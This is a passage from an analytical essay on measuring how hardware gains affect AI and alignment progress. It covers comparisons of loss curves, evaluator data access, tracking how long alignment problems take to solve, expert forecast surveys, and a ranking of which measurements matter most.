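OpenAI's loss curve gave outsiders their first long record of a leading company's pretraining. Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra hoped other companies would follow. Anthropic published its own curve four days after Mowshowitz called on it to do so. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyze OpenAI's curve and discuss what additional data would help.

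For the hardware question, the most valuable addition would be the training compute used for each point on the curve, which would let readers estimate how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. The start date of each run and the amount of compute idle at the time would help test gw's explanation.

Comparing companies would also require measuring loss in a common unit. Models split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. For example, if the total loss on a passage is 900, the average loss is 0.90 per token when the passage is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when it is split into 900. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its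 published losses may not correct for the change. OpenAI also admits that its test data are limited. A larger shared text that no company had trained on would be better.

Loss can't be the only outcome measured, because it sometimes diverges from test scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on one such case. The loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in early 2026, but two capability indices show no break in trend at that point. METR suggests, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, which could raise test scores while loss barely changes. Until the cause is known, the number of months that a doubling of compute is worth could depend on whether it is measured by loss or by capability.

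Evaluators working inside companies could collect data the companies won't publish. Each month they could record how much compute went to training, experiments, AI agents and safety research, how long experiments waited for chips, and how unreleased models scored. To protect secrets, they could publish changes instead of amounts, such as a 40% rise in experiment compute since January.

METR had a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where it could say whether its findings depended on redacted information and listed which important evidence it could discuss. Access alone didn't settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

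Davidson points out that METR's findings don't test the view that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. A longer record would help test it. If the view is right, waiting times for chips should grow and progress should level off as AI labor outgrows the supply of compute. Davidson reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident.

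### Timing alignment problems

Recording how long alignment problems take to solve would require little effort. A panel would list named problems, such as sycophancy and jailbreaks, note when someone first stated each one clearly, and decide in advance what counts as a solution. For example, the panel might require a fix to work on new models from two different developers a year later. Researchers could then see whether the time from statement to accepted solution shrinks as compute grows.

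The calculation has to include unsolved problems. Suppose four out of ten problems took two years each and the other six are still open after five years. Averaging only the solved ones gives two years. But the ten problems were open for 38 years in total and only four were solved, which is one solution per 9.5 years.

Few problems would have an accepted solution yet, so the first results would be very uncertain. Researchers might also start naming easier problems, which would look like faster progress. Even a real trend wouldn't prove that compute caused it, because the field has also gained people, money and better models to study.

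### Asking experts

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on how much progress the field would have lost if hardware had become cheaper more slowly. The answers need careful interpretation. If prices had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale, someone who thought cheaper hardware explained all AI progress should answer that half of that progress would have been lost. If faster chips directly supplied 11% to 23% of the growth in effective compute, as estimated earlier, the answer to the same question should be only about 6% to 12%, or higher if researchers also needed cheap compute to discover better methods.

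Respondents also have to guess whether companies would have spent more to make up for worse hardware. Giving the answer as a percentage implies that the same discoveries would have come later, even though some might never have been made on the graphics cards of 2011.

Experts' recent record on the pace of AI gives another reason for caution. In a December 2024 survey from AI Impacts, the median estimate of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed this and other forecasts:

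| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
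| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

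Todd blames two mistakes for his slowest forecasts. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake is about hardware, so an expert could have missed all these dates and still be right about how much chips matter. But the misses show that experts' intuitions about AI progress can be far off.

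Surveys may be more useful for finding out which evidence would change people's minds. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast as before over some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the groups gave 20.5% and 18%, so evidence of such AI would remove most of the disagreement between the groups. The sample was tiny, and on several questions participants' answers differed by orders of magnitude.

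In 2024, Forethought interviewed five AI researchers and asked them to imagine having 30 AI copies of each colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while compute grew at its usual rate. To test the hardware argument, a similar survey could ask researchers to imagine the reverse, with compute suddenly multiplying while the staff stays the same.

### Which measurements matter most

The formula gives a rough ranking. The table starts from the earlier example, in which researchers lose a little over one month, and changes one quantity at a time. A negative number means researchers get more done than they would have without the better chips.

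| Quantity | Range | Months of work lost | Width of the range, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment speed-up | 0% to 15% | 2.2 to −1.0 | 3.3 |
| Months per doubling of compute | 1.6 to 5.8 | −0.1 to 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Pass-through | 50% to 100% | 0.8 to 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Hardware gain | 1.8-fold to 2.2-fold | 0.8 to 1.5 | 0.8 |

The range for months per doubling comes from the earlier calculations. The other three ranges are guesses, and the one for alignment is the least supported. The top two rows are too close for their order to mean much, but either one can change whether researchers lose any time.

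The randomized trial should come first because it bears on both. The yearly training study should come next, since it would show how many algorithmic gains depend on scale, followed by company records of experiment compute and waiting times. Better figures on pass-through would help less, and better forecasts of chip performance would help least. The record of alignment problems addresses the largest uncertainty but would take years to produce a result, so someone should start it now.
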